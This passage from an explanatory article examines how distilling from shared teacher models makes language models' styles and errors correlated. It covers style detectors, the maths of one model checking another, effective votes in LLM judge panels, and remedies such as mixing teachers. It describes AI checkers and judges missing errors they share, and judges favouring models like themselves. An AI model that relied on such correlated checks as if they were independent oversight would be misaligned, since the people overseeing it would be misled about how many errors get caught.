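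The detectors did find Claude's traits, including its dry wit, in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Fable 5.2 had also correctly attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's to Moonshot AI. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shifts. K3's writing therefore seems to have moved towards Claude's. Such a change is more informative than resemblance alone, which is why Rawat and colleagues compare a student with its earlier self.

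The pattern still can't show whether the style came from Claude directly, from bought transcripts or from the web. The detectors' results also don't show which teacher a developer used most. Anthropic accused Alibaba and MiniMax of using Claude on a very large scale, yet their new models read like GPT. If they used Claude mainly for code and got ordinary prose from elsewhere, a test on stories and news articles would miss Claude's contribution. The persona study also found little of Claude's manner in K3's answers to its deception questions, so the resemblance may depend on the kind of text.

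### When one model checks another

Shared errors matter most when people use one model to catch another's mistakes. Suppose that each of two models errs in a share $p$ of cases, and that the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. Then

$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If one model checks another and each is wrong in 20 out of 100 cases, the checker is also wrong in about 4 of the 20 cases the first model gets wrong when their errors are independent, and in about 12 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

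A checker that is also wrong can still flag an error if its wrong answer is different. If the correlated checker gives the same answer 60% of the time when both models are wrong, as pairs did on Helm, about 7 of the 20 errors get through. If the models are independent and choose at random among three wrong answers, only about 1 gets through.

Larger groups don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters that would be equally informative:

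$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Adding more judges would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds $1/0.391$, or about 2.6 effective votes, however large $k$ becomes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested this with 32 models and found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes.

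Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items, and they labeled about half of those as contradictions when the majority didn't. The models may use a stricter definition of contradiction.

But majority voting also falls short on questions whose answers are set by law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

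A model used as a judge may also favour models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models whose errors overlapped more with their own, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a better Llama model's answers as right 67% of the time.

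When agents judge alike, a person can get the same decision from many of them. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 companies that each used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 companies each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random rankings would have left out $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since good recruiters would also agree about unsuitable applicants. Still, when models rank applicants alike, someone underrated by one model gains less from applying elsewhere.

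The same problem could affect a team in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. Using agents from different companies protects against it less than it appears to, particularly if both models learned from the same teacher.

### Ways to keep variety

Training on several teachers is an obvious remedy. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested it on two Llama chat models, using requests that Databricks employees wrote for Dolly. They trained each student on answers from one model, from four models or from people. They then used the original Llama to measure the perplexity of the student's new answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher values mean the student had moved further from Llama's usual text.

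| Who wrote the training answers | Llama 8B student | Llama 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no further training) | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one teacher's answers made the students' answers more predictable, while training on answers from four teachers made them less predictable and made the students better at predicting human writing. Training on human answers had by far the largest effect. It also most reduced the students' preference for their own text when judging, followed by training on answers from four models.

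However, the single teacher in this comparison was always a Llama model, while the group of four added three models from other families. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having an unfamiliar teacher rather than several teachers. Unpredictable answers also aren't necessarily good. On harmful requests, students trained on human answers tended to write worse responses than students trained on model answers.

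Jiang and colleagues warn that mixing teachers may achieve less than developers expect, because the teachers already give similar answers to open-ended requests. If every developer uses the same four teachers in the same proportions, each student's answers may become more varied while the students become more like one another, as in Boyd and Richerson's model of blending. To keep models different from one another, developers would need different mixtures, or human-written data that their competitors don't have. Schaffelder and Gatt measured each student separately, so they didn't test whether mixing makes students more alike.

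Changing how a trained model picks its tokens helps a little. When Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method designed to increase variety, 81% of the pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied instruction-tuning examples would be enough, because the preferences are already in the base model.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that Kohli's panels of judges lost to shared errors. Changing the judges was more promising. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that replacing one or two could make a panel both more accurate and more independent.
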